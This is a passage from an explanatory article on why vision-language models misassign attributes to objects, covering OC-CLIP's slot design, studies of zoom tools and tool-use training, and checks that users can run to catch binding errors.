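OC-CLIP divides each patch's attention weight among the slots, so a patch that goes mostly to the apple has little weight left for the car. Ordinary attention normalizes the weights over patches instead, so two objects can both draw heavily on the same patch. A few extra slots absorb the parts of the picture that the caption doesn't mention. OC-CLIP then compares each slot with its own phrase and checks the relations between slots, without compressing the whole scene into one vector.

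The researchers trained ordinary CLIP and OC-CLIP on the same collections of captioned photographs. Both models used the same type of vision encoder, with the same starting weights. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model chose the right caption over a wrong one.

| How the wrong caption differs | CLIP | OC-CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Two attributes swapped | 72.4 | 87.5 |
| Two objects swapped | 63.1 | 76.6 |
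| One attribute replaced | 87.0 | 87.9 |
| One object replaced | 95.4 | 94.6 |
| One object added | 93.4 | 91.1 |
| Wrong spatial relation (COCO photographs) | 45.6 | 86.3 |

OC-CLIP improved greatly on swaps but hardly at all on replacements and additions, which a model can often detect from a list of features alone. Among the remedies, OC-CLIP has the clearest evidence of acting on binding. Using DINOv2 as the encoder raised the score for swapped attributes slightly further, to 88.9%.

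Training CLIP on many swapped captions was less effective than using OC-CLIP. On computer-generated pictures of textured animals, CLIP reached 81% accuracy after training on 70% of the possible pairs of animals, with swapped captions for 70% of those pairs. OC-CLIP reached 97% on the same pairs without swapped captions. Removing the competition between slots lowered OC-CLIP's accuracy on a test of attributes from 89.0% to 85.9%, so the competition accounts for only part of its advantage. Comparing objects separately seems to matter more.

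OC-CLIP matches captions to pictures and doesn't write answers. Chatbots may not benefit in the same way, since most don't rely on the single-vector comparison that OC-CLIP repairs. OC-CLIP also depends on the program that splits up the caption. When researchers add OC-CLIP to an existing encoder, they can expect it to work only with words from OC-CLIP's own training. *Lost in the Slots* (2026) notes that earlier work had not established whether existing object-centric designs are enough to fix binding failures in practice.

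### Zooming in while reasoning

Some newer models can zoom in on part of a picture before answering. *Learning Where to Look* (2026) describes a set-up in which the model writes the coordinates of a box and a tool returns that region as a new image. The model can then answer or zoom again. This resembles looking at one object at a time, but zooming also enlarges details, so a better answer could come mostly from the enlargement rather than from better binding.

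Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, separated these effects for 2,753 wrong answers that a zoom had corrected. Three open models first received each picture, usually at reduced resolution. The researchers then changed only the second view. As a control, they repeated each change on a random region of the same size. The table shows the percentage of errors corrected on two benchmarks when the first picture had lost at least half its pixels, with the control in brackets.

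| Second look | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything but the target blanked out | 23 (9) | 38 (15) | 32 (15) |
| Crop added at the same level of detail | 20 (2) | 27 (4) | 21 (2) |
| Crop added and enlarged, using the same pixels | 67 (1) | 65 (2) | 74 (2) |

Blanking out the rest of the picture removes every other object whose features the models could have mistakenly assigned to the target. This corrected far fewer errors than enlarging the target did, so interference from other objects can't have been the main problem in these pictures. The enlarged crops contained no new detail, but they gave the models more image tokens for the same region. The models had therefore already received enough information to answer most of these questions, but had trouble reading it at the original size.

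This doesn't rule out binding errors elsewhere. The benchmarks favour small targets, and shrinking the pictures made them even smaller. Near full resolution, isolating the region without enlarging it corrected most of the errors. Doing so might also correct errors about a group of large, similar cups in a sharp photograph, but Ge and colleagues did not test such groups.

They also gave the models the right region. At the lowest resolution, the boxes the models chose themselves covered the target in only 19% to 62% of questions, depending on the model and benchmark. With those boxes, 33% to 78% of the errors were not corrected by any of the second looks. This is a particular problem for binding, because a model that picks the wrong cup will zoom in on that cup and may then seem even more justified in the colour it reports.

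Training a model to use a zoom tool can raise its scores without making the tool much better at correcting errors. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B repeatedly during such training, with and without the tool. At each point, they split the tool's effect into two parts:

accuracy with tool − accuracy without tool = errors corrected − right answers spoiled

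Both terms on the right are shares of all questions. If the tool corrects 8 answers out of 100 and spoils 5, it adds 3 points. Training that reduces the spoiled answers to 1 raises the benefit to 7 points, although the tool corrects no more errors. Ma and colleagues found that most of the improvement on six benchmarks came from the models getting better without the tool. The tool also did less harm but made limited progress in correcting errors. Their benchmarks don't measure binding errors separately.

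### Checks a user can run

Most users can't retrain a model or strengthen its position signals, as Cui and colleagues did with small models, but they can ask again in a different way and compare the answers. If the answers conflict, at least one is wrong, though answers that agree could still contain the same error. Researchers have measured related effects for some of these checks, but not how many binding errors each check catches or how often it casts doubt on a correct answer.

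**Asking by position, then by attribute.** After asking "What colour is the leftmost cup?", a user can ask "Where is the red cup?" in a new conversation, so that the model can't copy its first answer. If the model says that the leftmost cup is red but then places the red cup second, at least one answer is wrong. The check misses the error if the model swaps the same two cups both times, and it is less useful if several cups are red. It is untested, but InstaBind-Lite has both kinds of question for every object, so Xu and colleagues could use their existing answers to calculate how often a misbinding produces a conflict.

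**Asking again with a crop of the image** is the check with the most evidence behind it, but the results are mixed. Xu and colleagues found that cropping reduced misbinding in some of the older models they tested but didn't help the two commercial ones. Ge and colleagues used V\*, a benchmark about the attributes and positions of small objects. The two Qwen models were right 79% to 84% of the time with full-resolution pictures, and adding a crop of the right region raised this by 11 to 15 percentage points. However, the crop also turned 3 to 53 correct answers into wrong ones in each combination of model, benchmark and resolution.

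The user should choose the crop, because the model may select the wrong object again. Enlarging the crop before uploading it helps, even though this adds no detail. When the starting image was very small, objects became easier to read as it was enlarged, up to 6 to 12 times its original width and height. For text, the benefit levelled off at about 4 times, and much larger versions made results worse.

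**Mirroring the image** and asking the same question again can expose some binding errors. In the row with the red cup, the blue bowl and the green plate, a model that reads the bowl's colour one place too far to the left would answer "red". In the mirror image, the plate is to the left of the bowl, so the model would answer "green", and the mismatch reveals the error. A model that confuses the bowl with the cup because they look alike might answer "red" both times, and the error would go unnoticed. Nobody seems to have measured how well mirroring catches binding errors. Liu's experiment with diagrams gives some reason for optimism, since a second reading from a rotated copy exposed more errors than a second reading of the same view. Mirroring is unsuitable for pictures with text, and for questions about left and right the user has to reverse the expected answer.

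A user can ask the model to give each object's coordinates before its colour, then check whether the points land on the right objects. Models use different coordinate scales. Qwen3-VL's boxes run from 0 to 1000 in each direction, according to *Learning Where to Look*, so a horizontal value of 250 means a quarter of the way across any picture. A point on the wrong object is a useful warning, but a point on the right one doesn't prove that the model read the colour there.

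Pointing may not help models without suitable training. When Haputhanthri and colleagues prompted the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B to point, it counted extremely badly. Its attention moved from object to object, but less precisely than after training.

**Comparison with a separate detector.** An object detector is a program that outputs a box and a label for each object it finds. To check the colour of the third cup from the left, a user can sort the detector's cup boxes by horizontal position, crop the third one and look at it. Because the sorting is arithmetic, it avoids the step in which a vision-language model may select the wrong cup. Asking a system to find "the third cup from the left" directly would bring that problem back. If the detector misses the second cup, however, the fourth will be third in the list, and the user will check the wrong one. The benefit of this method for binding errors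 has not been measured.
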